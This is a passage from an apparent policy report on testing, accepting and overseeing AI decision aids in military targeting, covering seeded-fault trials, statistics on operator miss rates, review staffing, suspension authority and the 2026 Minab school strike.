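The unit should choose the 20 by the stakes first. A recommendation to send a drone for another look can take the short route even if the aid's confidence is low, while a proposed strike near homes should get every check even if confidence is high. The unit can then add checks when confidence is low, but should never remove them because it is high. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) describes an arrangement in which users accept advice above a set confidence threshold and work out the remaining cases themselves before looking at the advice. This would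 be dangerous for strikes, because the aid's most confident mistakes would get the least scrutiny. Giving the full sequence to a random tenth of the short-route cases would take about seven more minutes and show what the short route misses.

The extra seconds also rarely cause delay when something other than approval limits the unit's pace. If a unit can carry out only four strikes an hour, it can usually spend another minute approving each one without slowing down. But an air-defence crew with one minute in total doesn't have time for the full sequence, so the designer has to choose the single check most likely to expose a mistake.

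## Testing operator and aid together and deciding on acceptance

Only a trial with the people who will use an approval screen can show whether a change to it helps them catch more mistakes. Testing the software alone can even favour the wrong product. Suppose a buyer compares two aids over 1,000 cases. The first is right 90 per cent of the time and its operators approve 20 per cent of its errors, so 20 wrong recommendations get through. The second is right 97 per cent of the time, but its operators have got used to agreeing with it and approve 90 per cent of its errors, so 27 get through. The second aid would score higher in a test of the software alone, but the unit that bought it would approve more wrong strikes.

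### Counting both kinds of mistake

Three figures determine the number of wrong approvals:

wrong approvals = cases × aid's error rate × share of its errors that operators approve

Testing the aid alone measures only its error rate. The share of those errors that operators approve depends on their training, screen and workload, so two units with the same software can have very different results.

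Operators also reject good advice, and the buyer has to count that too:

good advice rejected = cases × share of recommendations that are right × share of those that operators reject

Suppose the wary operators of the 90 per cent aid reject 10 per cent of its sound recommendations, while those of the 97 per cent aid reject 2 per cent.

| Per 1,000 cases | 90 per cent aid | 97 per cent aid |
|---|---|---|
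| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 30 |
| Share that operators approve | 20% | 90% |
| **Wrong approvals** | 20 | 27 |
| Sound recommendations | 900 | 970 |
| Share that operators reject | 10% | 2% |
| **Good advice rejected** | 90 | 19 |

The 97 per cent aid leads to seven more wrong approvals and 71 fewer wrong rejections. It is the better choice unless a wrong approval does more than about ten times as much harm as a wrong rejection. For strikes on buildings, a commander might well set that ratio higher than ten. For warnings of incoming missiles, rejecting good advice could be the deadlier mistake. The buyer should write the ratio down before the trial, because afterwards it is easy to pick one that favours the product everybody already wanted. If better training cut the share of the aid's errors that operators approve from 90 per cent to below 67, the 97 per cent aid would lead to fewer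 wrong approvals as well as fewer wrong rejections.

Figures from other studies cannot replace a trial of the operator and aid together. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives counts from seven medical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. By those counts, depending on the study, clinicians ended up with the wrong answer in 14 to 71 per cent of the cases the AI got wrong and rejected 5 to 20 per cent of its correct answers.

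A trial should sometimes also record what operators think before they see the advice, to show which errors the advice caused. In a study of heart traces, clinicians finished with the wrong answer in 180 of the 252 readings where the AI was wrong. In 168 of those 180, they had already misread the trace before seeing the advice. They abandoned a correct answer only 12 times, so a course on automation bias could have prevented very few of these errors. In a study of bowel endoscopy, by contrast, clinicians abandoned a correct answer in 540 of the 1,666 cases where they finished with the wrong answer after wrong advice.

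### Operators alone, the aid alone, and both together

A proper trial has three arms, or groups of cases. Operators handle the first alone, the aid handles the second alone, and they handle the third together. Evaluators need the first arm to tell whether the aid helps, and the second to tell whether operators improve the aid's output or make it worse.

In the example above, operators of the 90 per cent aid stop 80 of its 100 wrong recommendations but also reject 90 sound ones, so together they make 110 mistakes where the aid alone would have made 100. Operators of the 97 per cent aid stop three of its 30 wrong recommendations, and the pair makes 46 mistakes where the aid alone would have made 30. A buyer who looked only at overall accuracy would remove the operators from both units, even though those using the 90 per cent aid catch most of its errors. Testers should therefore report wrong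 approvals and wrong rejections separately for each arm.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scoring. On average, people working with AI beat people alone by 0.64, but did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The shortfall was 0.27 in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as an officer does when approving or refusing a strike.

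The combination of people and AI beat both by 0.46 when people were better on their own, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy, the AI with 73 per cent and the two together with 69 per cent. When the task was to identify birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the machine. This should worry armed forces, because they tend to buy aids for work they expect the machine to do better.

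Campagner and colleagues found the same pattern and call it a "dominance trap". In four of their seven studies the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and in all four the two together did worse than the AI alone. When those clinicians overruled the AI, they were wrong more often than right. Testers can use any trial log to calculate how often operators were right when they overruled the aid.

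Newer AI has not removed the problem. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search for, read and pool experiments with generative AI. By 26 October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 of these results came from experiments that had also tested the AI alone, so most of the research could not have revealed the shortfall. People checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage, and some entries are probably wrong. Still, the pattern matches the 2024 result, which came from almost entirely different studies.

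Individual experiments vary widely around these averages. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) compared two ways of managing stock, people with an optimisation program and a language model with the program. People who used both the model and the program did about 10 per cent better than the better of these. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians with a language model did not always beat the model alone. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (2026) is closer to the work of reviewing targets, because its teams checked whether published research held up. AI-assisted teams had no measurable advantage over human-only teams and detected fewer major errors.

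Short experiments may underestimate how well people and AI perform together. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Participants typically had 30 trials and no practice, and only ten papers included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case. People and AI together tended to do better with this feedback, especially when the AI also explained its answers, but none of the experiments varied feedback deliberately, so something else may explain the difference. A military trial should therefore give operators time to get to know the aid before anyone scores their joint performance, but it should not give them faster or clearer feedback than they will get in service, where the truth about a strike may take weeks to emerge or never emerge.

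### Building the trial

The Department of Defense's testing instruction, *DoDI 5000.89* (2020), already calls for "actual operators performing end-to-end scenarios in a controlled environment" while a system is in development. For a decision aid, these operators should be analysts and officers from the unit that will receive it, working their normal shifts with as many cases waiting as they expect in service. The supplier's engineers would be poor substitutes because they know where the aid fails.

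Testers use recorded cases with known answers and add seeded faults, which are wrong outputs inserted on purpose to see whether operators catch them. They draw the faults from the list of failure modes. A trial of the launcher-marking aid might include the following.

| What testers present | Example | What they count |
|---|---|---|
| Sound recommendations | Launchers that the aid marked correctly | Share that operators reject |
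| Wrong marks | A grain trailer at harvest time, or a mark 300 metres out of place | Share that operators approve |
| Missing marks | A real launcher whose mark the testers deleted | Share that operators find anyway |
| Lost or misleading feeds | Frozen video beneath a running clock, or no-strike data that disappears | Time until someone notices, and approvals in the meantime |
| Cases outside the operating envelope | Darkness, a town, a new camera | Share that operators hold |
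| Loss of the aid | A blank screen in the middle of a shift | Time until the fallback begins, and the area it covers |

Deleted marks deserve particular care, because a trial is one of the few occasions when anyone can measure omission errors properly.

Cases outside the operating envelope test the operators more than the software. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, reports that Maven's image recognition was first trained on Middle Eastern and Afghan scenes and was of little use for tracking refugees in Ukraine when Russia invaded. Its developers then had to add satellite images of Ukraine. In a trial with a case like this, the operator passes by holding the case and reporting that the aid is outside its operating envelope, even if the aid's mark happens to be right.

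Each operator can do half her cases with the aid and half without, as long as she never sees the same case twice. Testers should assign cases at random so that neither half is easier, and have half the operators begin without the aid. The aid-only arm takes very little extra work, since testers can score the aid's recorded output on the same cases. The trial network must have no connection to any firing unit, because somebody could act on a planted target that leaked into a live list.

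Testers also have to decide how often to plant faults. Suppose the aid is expected to be wrong three times in 100 and they want to present 60 faults. At that rate they need 2,000 cases, or 50 shifts of 40 cases each. If they plant a fault in every tenth case, 15 shifts are enough. But operators who keep finding errors will look harder than they would in service, so they will catch more faults in the trial than they would in real use. Testers can compromise by running most of the trial at the higher rate and a few long stretches at the realistic one. If operators catch noticeably fewer faults in the long stretches, the testers should base the acceptance decision on those results.

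### How many seeded faults are enough

If operators catch all of 60 seeded faults, their true miss rate might still be above zero. Had it been 5 per cent, they would have had a 95 per cent chance of catching each fault and only about a 4.6 per cent chance (0.95 to the power of 60) of catching them all. Testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below 5 per cent. The general rule comes from solving

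(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

where n is the number of independent faults, all of them caught, and p is the highest miss rate that the result still leaves plausible. Sixty faults support a claim of 5 per cent, and 300 support a claim of 1 per cent.

A single miss in 60 faults weakens the claim by raising the highest plausible miss rate to about 8 per cent, and testers would need about 95 faults with only one miss to bring it back to 5 per cent. Spreading the faults over many failure modes also weakens the claim. If the 60 faults cover six failure modes equally, operators see ten of each, and catching all ten still leaves a miss rate of 26 per cent plausible for that kind of fault. Testers should therefore plant most of their faults in the few failure modes that could kill people.

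The rule also assumes that the faults are independent, which they aren't if the same few people face all of them. Suppose one operator in five across the force never opens the image before approving, and a trial gives six operators 50 faults each. There is a 26 per cent chance (0.8 to the power of 6) that all six are careful. If they caught every fault, the testers would report a miss rate below 1 per cent for a force that misses about 20 per cent. Giving the same six people more faults would not help. The trial would need 14 operators, chosen at random, to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one who never opens the image.

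Statisticians can allow for smaller differences between people by reducing the effective number of trials. If a tenth of the variation in catching faults comes from differences between operators, 300 faults shared by six people count as roughly 51 independent ones (300 divided by 1 + 49 × 0.1), which support a miss rate of about 6 per cent instead of 1. The same 300 faults would count as about 214 if 60 people handled five each. A buyer with a fixed budget should therefore usually pay for more operators before more cases per operator.

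### Trust questionnaires and what operators do

Asking operators how far they trust an aid takes much less effort than running 2,000 cases past them. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested whether such answers predict behaviour. At the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, 17 Army aviators each completed four trials of about five minutes, handling four simulated flying tasks at once. They could hand any task to automation, which was 70 per cent reliable in two trials and 90 per cent reliable in the other two. They filled in a questionnaire about their general trust in automation before the trials and another about this system after each one.

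The two questionnaires agreed with each other, but neither predicted how much the aviators used the automation. The kind of task mattered more, with aviators choosing to hand over resource management in 59 of 68 trials but communications in only 25. When they felt overloaded, they were also more likely to accept the system's offer to take over. They used the automation about as much when it was 70 per cent reliable as when it was 90 per cent, although it was wrong three times as often at the lower level. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both levels seemed good enough to the aviators.

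With only 17 people, a correlation between trust and use would have to be nearly 0.5 to reach statistical significance, so the study could easily have missed a modest link. The aviators also had only five minutes to learn how reliable the automation was. They were handing over tasks rather than judging recommendations, so the study didn't measure how often they would have approved a wrong one. Still, it shows that a buyer should not accept a questionnaire as evidence of calibrated reliance. The West Point experiment supports this, since cadets and civilians reported similar trust but followed wrong advice at different rates.

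The laboratory had earlier tried to change drone operators' trust. Wilson, Long and colleagues, in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, gave 22 Army operators an hour-long simulated mission with an aid that reported enemy armoured vehicles. The aid's alerts were right 90 per cent of the time for 11 operators and 70 per cent of the time for the other 11. The operators had to check each alert before it disappeared.

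Two standard trust questionnaires found no difference between the groups, but answers to two individual questions did differ. Operators with the better aid were more inclined to say that it analysed problems consistently and that they would believe it over themselves when unsure. The gap in trust was widest among the most tired operators, most of whom had started the session after a duty day of more than twelve hours. But the researchers had planned for 34 participants and had only 22, and dividing them by aid and by three levels of tiredness leaves fewer than four per group on average. The result is a good reason to test tired operators, but it is weak evidence of how they will behave. Wilson and colleagues also recorded how often operators clicked on the aid's suggestions, but their published results cover only the questionnaires.

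A trial log can record what a questionnaire can't, including whether the operator opened the image, how long she looked at it, whether she consulted a source the aid did not use, and how she responded to each seeded fault. A questionnaire afterwards can help testers interpret the log. If an operator approved nine out of ten seeded faults but says she distrusts the aid, the testers should ask about her workload and orders before sending her for training on trust.

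### Accept, accept with limits, or refuse

The accepting authority should set the pass thresholds before the trial and judge separately each part of the requirement that the aid fail controllably. A unit that can always return to manual work but never notices a wrong mark from the aid should get no partial credit, because it will never know when to return. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, take the same approach for military AI in general. They propose five gates, including "justified confidence" and "human readiness", and a system must meet the minimum at each. They criticise the technology readiness levels that the Pentagon has long used, because a system can pass a field demonstration and still fail on inputs unlike its training data.

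The table below gives an imaginary result for the launcher-marking aid, with 20 operators in the trial.

| Part | What the trial found | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Know | 19 operators picked out at least eight of the ten cases the aid got wrong. One picked out six | Accept. The operator who fell short works without the aid until she passes |
| Notice | The stale-data warning appeared within five seconds in all 60 lost feeds. Operators caught 97 of 100 wrong marks over farmland, but 11 of 20 on the edge of towns | Accept over farmland. Refuse over towns |
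| Stop | Operators cancelled in time in 82 of 100 trials with 30 doubtful marks an hour, and in 99 of 100 with 12 an hour | Accept with a cap of 12 an hour. Any further marks wait, and no strike may rest on them |
| Limit | Testers tried 60 times to approve a fifth strike without an outside comparison. The software blocked every attempt, including those from a supervisor's account | Accept |
| Carry on | The section was searching by hand within 15 minutes in all eight drills, but in three it started from the aid's last map | Accept only after the supplier makes old marks disappear when the aid stops, and the section passes new drills |
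| **Overall** | | **Accept with limits once the section has passed the new drills. Approval ends at the next software update** |

The requirement asked operators to notice nine wrong marks in ten. They caught 97 of 100, which supports the claim that they meet it, because the true miss rate is plausibly no higher than about 8 per cent, before allowing for differences between operators. Catching 92 would also have met the requirement as worded, but a true miss rate of 14 per cent would then have been plausible. The eight drills are much weaker evidence. Even if all eight had gone perfectly, the true failure rate could be as high as three in ten, and the authority should say so in the approval instead of recording a simple pass.

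Even at these rates of noticing and cancelling, about four wrong marks in every 100 still get through, so the limit of four strikes has to stay.

A condition is useful only if someone can recognise when it applies and enforce it. The software can block the aid over towns by checking a map, and it can count doubtful marks per hour. Nobody can enforce a condition such as "use only when operators are alert" on a night shift. If operators had caught only 70 of 100 wrong marks in daylight over farmland, the failure would have occurred in the main conditions the aid is intended for, and no limit could exclude it. The authority should then refuse the aid until the supplier or the unit has changed something and repeated the trial.

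Comparing operators' results with and without the aid can also justify refusing it. If operators approve as many wrong targets with the aid as without it, and find no more real ones, the aid has made the unit dependent on software without improving its work. If the aid still saves staff, the authority should openly state that as its reason for accepting it, and confirm that the unit didn't make the saving by abandoning the checks.

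Even if the aid alone makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than the operator and aid together, that is not enough reason to remove the operators. The law still requires someone to verify targets, and the trial contained only the failures its designers thought of. It is better to find out which good recommendations operators reject and why, and perhaps to divide the work differently. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in the newer experiments where people and AI handled separate parts of a task, although they warn that this comparison does not establish cause.

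### Model cards and official guidance

ARI proposed in April 2026 that Congress require military AI systems to be certified before the Pentagon awards a contract. A supplier would have to show that its system meets standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability. It would also have to deliver a model card, a standard document that commercial developers publish voluntarily. The card would list the system's training data and the gaps in them, the conditions in which testers have validated the system, its known failure modes, and uses for which it is not certified.

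This would give testers much of what they need to choose seeded faults and would stop a supplier from quietly omitting the conditions nobody has tested. But certification before a contract comes too early to cover the unit that will use the aid, and ARI's list of contents does not include the share of errors that operators approve. After the unit's own trial, a buyer could add to the card how many seeded faults the unit's operators saw, how many they approved and how fast they were working.

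ARI also wants a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive it if they notified Congress, and urgent defensive systems would be exempt. ARI argues that people cannot form even a basic picture of a situation in less than about three seconds and gain little after about seven. It presents five seconds as the minimum that makes judgement possible, not as a guarantee of good judgement. Five seconds would be far too short to show that operators of a decision aid can stop an error, since comparing one position with a fresh image can take a minute. ARI cites the Tornado accident and says the Patriot operator had less than ten seconds, but the British inquiry said the crew had about a minute.

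Under official American guidance, testers should now include people in their tests, but each programme sets its own pass marks. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for testing during development, lists calibrated trust and human-machine teaming among the areas where testing "will be critical to avoid costly rework". The department's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

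*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written partly by staff from the Pentagon's AI office, describes how a programme could assemble the results. Developers state what they claim for a system, support each claim with evidence and have the people affected review the argument. The main claim is that the system will do its job within a defined scope without unacceptable risk. Developers have to reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever an unexpected risk appears. The framework deliberately sets no acceptable level of performance or risk. A programme could therefore follow it and still approve an aid whose operators miss half its errors, if those who accept the argument think that tolerable. With the acceptance table, they would have to justify a specific number.

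### Whether "fit" could replace reliability

Pfaff (2026), who directs a research department at the US Army War College, argues in *From Reliability to Fit* that error rates are a poor way to judge an important class of aids, those that propose plans or predict what an enemy will do. A plan may fail and still have been the best one available, or succeed for reasons unrelated to the aid. He accepts reliability as a standard for software that identifies vehicles, because somebody can check the answer and retrain the model. He borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which have none.

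For mysteries, Pfaff would ask how well the whole arrangement of people, software and procedures fits its surroundings. Representational fit is whether the arrangement detects and presents what matters. Inferential fit is whether it produces plausible explanations that people can act on, and adaptive fit is whether it updates its assessment when events change. Commanders would judge all three repeatedly as operations unfold. Pfaff also cites the argument that AI is often most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching it. The two aids at the start of this section fit that pattern, but a large enough gain in accuracy outweighs the lost attention.

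Pfaff is right that a planning aid needs a different test, and his insistence on judging the staff and software together is consistent with the case for three arms. But fit has a serious weakness as a criterion for acceptance, because he gives no measurements or thresholds for it and a supplier could explain away almost any poor result as a stage in adaptation. He also compares a headquarters to a predator, which needs to catch only enough prey to survive, but that standard is too low for an aid whose errors include striking the wrong house.

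Parts of fit can still be measured. In an exercise, the controllers know the opposing side's plan, so even questions about enemy intent have known answers. The controllers could move the main enemy attack to another road halfway through and time how long each staff takes to notice. If staffs without the aid revise their estimate after 40 minutes and staffs with it take 90, the aid is making them slower to adapt, and an authority could refuse it on that evidence. To measure inferential fit, officers who don't know which staff had the aid could grade the explanations. Many predictions can also be checked within days. If an aid gives a 70 per cent chance that a brigade will cross a river by Thursday, testers can check on Friday, and after enough such forecasts they can tell whether the aid's percentages are calibrated.

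Exercises are expensive, however, and each yields only a few plans. If a planning aid completed 12 independent exercises without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 22 per cent. Measuring fit this way can justify refusing an aid that plainly makes a staff perform worse, but it can seldom justify much confidence in one that passes. An authority that accepts a planning aid on such evidence should keep another way of making the plan and require the staff to use it regularly.

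## Training operators and keeping control in service

An acceptance trial shows how one group of operators used one version of a decision aid over a few weeks. Afterwards, operators change posts, the supplier updates the software and the enemy adapts. While the aid is in service, the unit must train people on its known failures, set the number of reviewers, log approvals and rejections, watch for drift, retest after each update, rehearse the fallback, suspend the aid when it crosses a limit, and investigate incidents. Published guidance seems limited on several of these duties, particularly on who may suspend an aid, so most units will have to write their own rules.

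### Teaching people how the aid fails

The cases the aid got wrong and the faults operators missed in the acceptance trial make good teaching material. A new operator should work through these before her first shift, mixed with cases the aid got right, because someone who has seen only failures may start rejecting correct marks too. The unit needs to add new cases from its own log about once a month, or operators will memorize the pictures.

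The course should also teach analysts how to get a wrong record corrected and where each kind of record comes from, so they can tell when two screens share a source. Commanders should take it too, since they decide how fast everyone else works.

There is little direct evidence that such training works. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians did, but nobody had trained them to. A unit could gather its own evidence by teaching the failure cases to half its new operators in the first week and to the rest in the second, and comparing how many seeded faults each group catches between the two sessions.

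### Handlers instead of users

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes much more demanding preparation. He thinks people who work with opaque AI in war should see themselves as handlers of a particular system, like a soldier who handles a combat assault dog. The soldier cannot see into the dog's mind but knows from long acquaintance when it is likely to misbehave. An AI system's future handlers would likewise be present while developers trained it, learn what data went into it, and try to trick or break it. In the field they would judge whether conditions were safe enough to use it, and halt a strike if they were not. Afterwards they would help technicians find faults and have a say in any retraining. Wood points out that the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 wants personnel to have an "appropriate understanding" of AI but doesn't explain how they should get it.

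Wood acknowledges where his comparison between AI systems and dogs fails. A networked AI system can repeat one mistake across many units, which a dog cannot. An AI system's mistake may also point to a fault in its training that affects many other cases, whereas a dog's mistake is usually a reaction to one frightening moment. People can also grow too attached to machines. Wood cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a disabled robot. He calls his account a sketch and leaves the practical problems to later work with military professionals.

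The weakest part of the proposal is its reliance on "gut feelings", which Wood expects to give handlers a quick check when they have no time for a slower one. He concedes in a footnote that pet owners are not always the best at predicting what their animals will do, even though they know them well. The Australian trainee officers described earlier were overwhelmingly confident even when they were wrong. A unit that likes the idea should therefore let handlers stop a strike on a gut feeling but never approve one on that basis, and it should test whether they can pick out the cases the aid gets wrong.

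Maven also has too many users, more than 100,000 by September 2026, for all of them to sit in on its development. If the Pentagon replaces the language model Maven uses, much of their sense of how the old one behaved will no longer be useful. It would be more practical to have two or three handlers in each unit, who help testers choose seeded faults, teach their colleagues and take part in every retest. Wood would also hold the handler responsible for what the AI system does. That is fair for faults the handler could have seen, but a targeting aid may also go wrong because of errors in the records it reads, which the handler doesn't maintain.

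### Fourteen minutes each, or three

With ten reviewers on duty at any time, there are 14,400 minutes of review time a day (10 × 24 × 60). That allows 14.4 minutes for each recommendation if the aid makes 1,000 a day, and 2.9 minutes if it makes 5,000.

Both figures apply only if nobody takes a break or consults a colleague. The table also gives results for reviewers who spend 45 minutes of each hour on cases, with a fifth of the cases needing a second reviewer for the same length of time. The last two rows reverse the calculation, starting from a minimum of ten minutes per review.

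| | 1,000 a day | 5,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes each, without breaks | 14.4 | 2.9 |
| With breaks | 10.8 | 2.2 |
| With breaks and second opinions | 9.0 | 1.8 |
| Reviewers on duty to allow ten minutes | 12 | 56 |
| Staff needed to keep that many on duty | about 50 | about 235 |

The staff figures assume eight-hour shifts and a five-day week, so each post staffed around the clock needs 4.2 people, before allowing for leave and sickness. These people may be hard to find. Jack Shanahan, who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that even in 2017 he could barely fill targeting posts, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

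Recommendations also arrive unevenly. If half of the 1,000 come in the six hours before a planned attack, ten reviewers who spend nine minutes on each will finish 250 and leave 250 waiting. Legal advice could be a tighter limit still. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) explains that in British targeting a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it should happen at all. If one lawyer on duty had to see every recommendation, they would have 86 seconds for each at 1,000 a day and 17 seconds at 5,000.

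Summers argues that Western forces cannot keep their present standard of oversight at machine speed, and that they should redesign it instead of abandoning it. The simplest redesign is to cap the number of recommendations reviewed each day. With a ten-minute minimum for each review and the same breaks and second opinions, ten reviewers can handle 900 recommendations a day. If the aid produces 5,000, the other 4,100 wait, and nobody may use them to justify a strike. To reduce the backlog, a commander can add reviewers or raise the aid's alert threshold, but a higher threshold means missing more real targets.

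### What the log can show

For each recommendation, the log should record the software version, when the operator opened the case, which sources she consulted, what she decided and, if it later becomes known, whether she was right.

| Sign | Worrying explanation | Innocent explanation | How to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals near 100% | People approve without checking | The aid is nearly always right, or somebody removed the bad cases earlier | Seeded faults |
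| Shrinking review times | Fatigue, a quota or misplaced trust | Practice, or easier cases | Seeded faults, and which sources people open |
| Rejections that cluster in one unit | That unit distrusts the aid | The aid fails in that unit's sector, or its reviewers are better | Another unit reviews the same cases without seeing the first decisions |

The more accurate an aid is, the harder it is to tell from the approval rate whether a reviewer is checking its recommendations. If an aid is right 97 per cent of the time, a perfect reviewer approves 97 cases in 100 and a reviewer who never looks approves all 100. Over a shift of 40 cases, the difference is about one case.

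Average review times can mislead as well. Nine reviews of one minute and one of 91 minutes average ten minutes, so a supervisor should look at the shortest reviews first. The log also doesn't show whether an operator was studying a case or had left it open while on the telephone. If review times fall by half but operators catch as many seeded faults as before, they have probably become quicker rather than less careful.

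Suppose one unit rejects 30 per cent of recommendations and its neighbours reject 5 per cent. A second unit could review 100 of the first unit's cases. If it rejects mostly the same ones, the aid probably performs poorly in that sector. If it approves the ones the first unit rejected, the first unit may be too suspicious, though it would take later evidence about the targets to show which unit was right.

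None of these patterns reveals a target the aid never marked, so someone still has to search a sample of the images without the aid. Supervisors should be careful about using logs to rate individuals, because analysts who learn that the software counts opened images will open every image, whether or not they look at it.

### Drift, updates and drills

Drift is gradual change that makes earlier test results out of date. The aid's surroundings can drift, for instance when crops grow or the enemy buys different trucks, and so can the operators' habits. To detect changes in the surroundings, the unit can check a fixed number of alerts against outside evidence every month. In the quiet sector from the earlier example, about 27 per cent of the launcher aid's alerts were right. Of 200 alerts, about 54 should therefore be right, and chance would usually leave the count between 42 and 66, so a count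 of 35 would need an explanation. The checks have to continue for as long as the aid is in use, unlike the two-week sample reported for Lavender.

Approval should lapse at each software update, because an update can make the aid behave differently from what operators have learned to expect. If the supplier issues an update every two weeks and a retest takes three weeks, a unit that installs each update immediately will never be using a version it has tested. The unit should keep the old version until the new one passes, and ask for fewer updates. If an urgent security fix has to be installed before the retest, the unit can work under a lower cap until the retest is finished. New maps and target lists also count as updates, since they can change the aid's recommendations even if its code stays the same.

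The unit should rehearse the fallback without warning, in the middle of a shift and without the aid's last map. If a section has four shift teams and holds one drill a month, each team practises only three times a year.

### Who can suspend the aid

The Pentagon's "governable" principle does not specify who may deactivate a system. The shift officer should be able to suspend the aid for the whole unit without asking anyone. The unit's commander and the accepting authority should also have this power. Only the accepting authority should be able to lift a suspension, after seeing evidence that the cause is fixed. Commanders have the strongest reasons to keep a fast aid running, so a commander alone should not be able to overrule the shift officer.

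A shift officer may hesitate to stop a system that everyone is waiting for, so some limits should trigger suspension automatically. For example, operators might face 20 seeded faults a week on a copy of the screen with no link to any firing unit, and the aid would stop if they caught 14 or fewer. If they normally catch 90 per cent, bad luck alone would trigger this about once in 90 weeks. If their true rate had fallen to 60 per cent, the rule would have an 87 per cent chance of detecting it each week. A fall to 80 per cent would take about five weeks to detect on average. Operators would know they were being tested, so their rate in service is probably somewhat lower than their score.

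Suspending the aid also means withdrawing its earlier outputs and starting the fallback. An air-defence crew that cannot safely switch off the whole aid might suspend automatic recommendations against aircraft but leave missile warnings on, if the crew has rehearsed working that way.

### Why RUSI puts the organisation first

An operator can notice a fault without her organisation doing anything about it. In *Trust in AI*, a paper for RUSI, Balis and O'Neill (2022) divide trust in military AI into five points: the purpose, the data, the process, the output, and the organisation around them. They describe the five as multiplicative, so zero trust at any one point makes overall trust zero. They call the organisation the most difficult point and arguably the most critical, because armed forces have changed their structures and careers far more slowly than their technology.

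Balis and O'Neill worry about people trusting AI too little as well as too much, but they give no scale for trust, so the multiplication is a metaphor. Reporting a fault, however, does work roughly like multiplication. Suppose an analyst has a 90 per cent chance of noticing a wrong record, a 50 per cent chance of entering the correction where others will see it, and an 80 per cent chance that somebody then acts. The error gets fixed 36 per cent of the time. Training her to notice every wrong record would raise this to 40 per cent, while a tool that always passed her correction on would raise it to 72 per cent.

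In one story, French parachutists lost confidence when a machine began packing their parachutes, and it helped when the army made the machine's supervisor jump with a parachute chosen at random. The supplier of a targeting aid and the staff officer who approves the aid's recommendations take no comparable risk, since the people who suffer from a mistake are usually far away. An armed force has to make up for that by deliberately looking for errors and holding somebody to account for them.

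### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the country's south. Airwars (2026), which documents civilian casualties, records at least two missiles, the first at about 11.20 am. A teacher who survived said the second came less than a minute later. Staff had heard that war had begun and were sending the children home, but many parents had half an hour's notice or less.

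Counts of the dead from the Iran school strike have come closer together since March, when Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) repeated that figure. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials. In April the local prosecutor lowered the Iranian figure from 168 to 156, including 120 pupils and an unborn child. By October Airwars had identified 157 people by name, 123 of them children.

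The school stood less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. It was inside the compound until a wall was built between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Livingstone. American records still listed the building as military. In 2019 an intelligence analyst flagged the change to the site in a digital tool, but the tool was not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited by The Decoder. The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years late.

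The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019 and should already have shown the wall, so old imagery can't be the whole explanation. Someone also needed to compare it with older images and ask what the building was now used for.

### How the explanation changed

The New York Times reported the first official account on 11 March. A preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, and officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had produced the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. A week later, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that former military officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed the people who compile target lists. Reviewers would have checked the target again in the 24 to 48 hours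 before the strike. If anything had seemed odd, they could have asked for software to compare satellite images, but it was unclear whether anyone had. Albergotti thought AI was unlikely to make this error because an internet search would have found the school, but an AI system would run that search only if someone had set it to look beyond the target database.

By July, officials had told CNN that senior commanders ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence for the sake of "expediency", and that this led directly to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. If they are right, commanders did more than overlook a record; they knowingly accepted a risk. That would also matter legally, since serious violations can be war crimes when people commit them recklessly, not just deliberately, according to Human Rights Watch.

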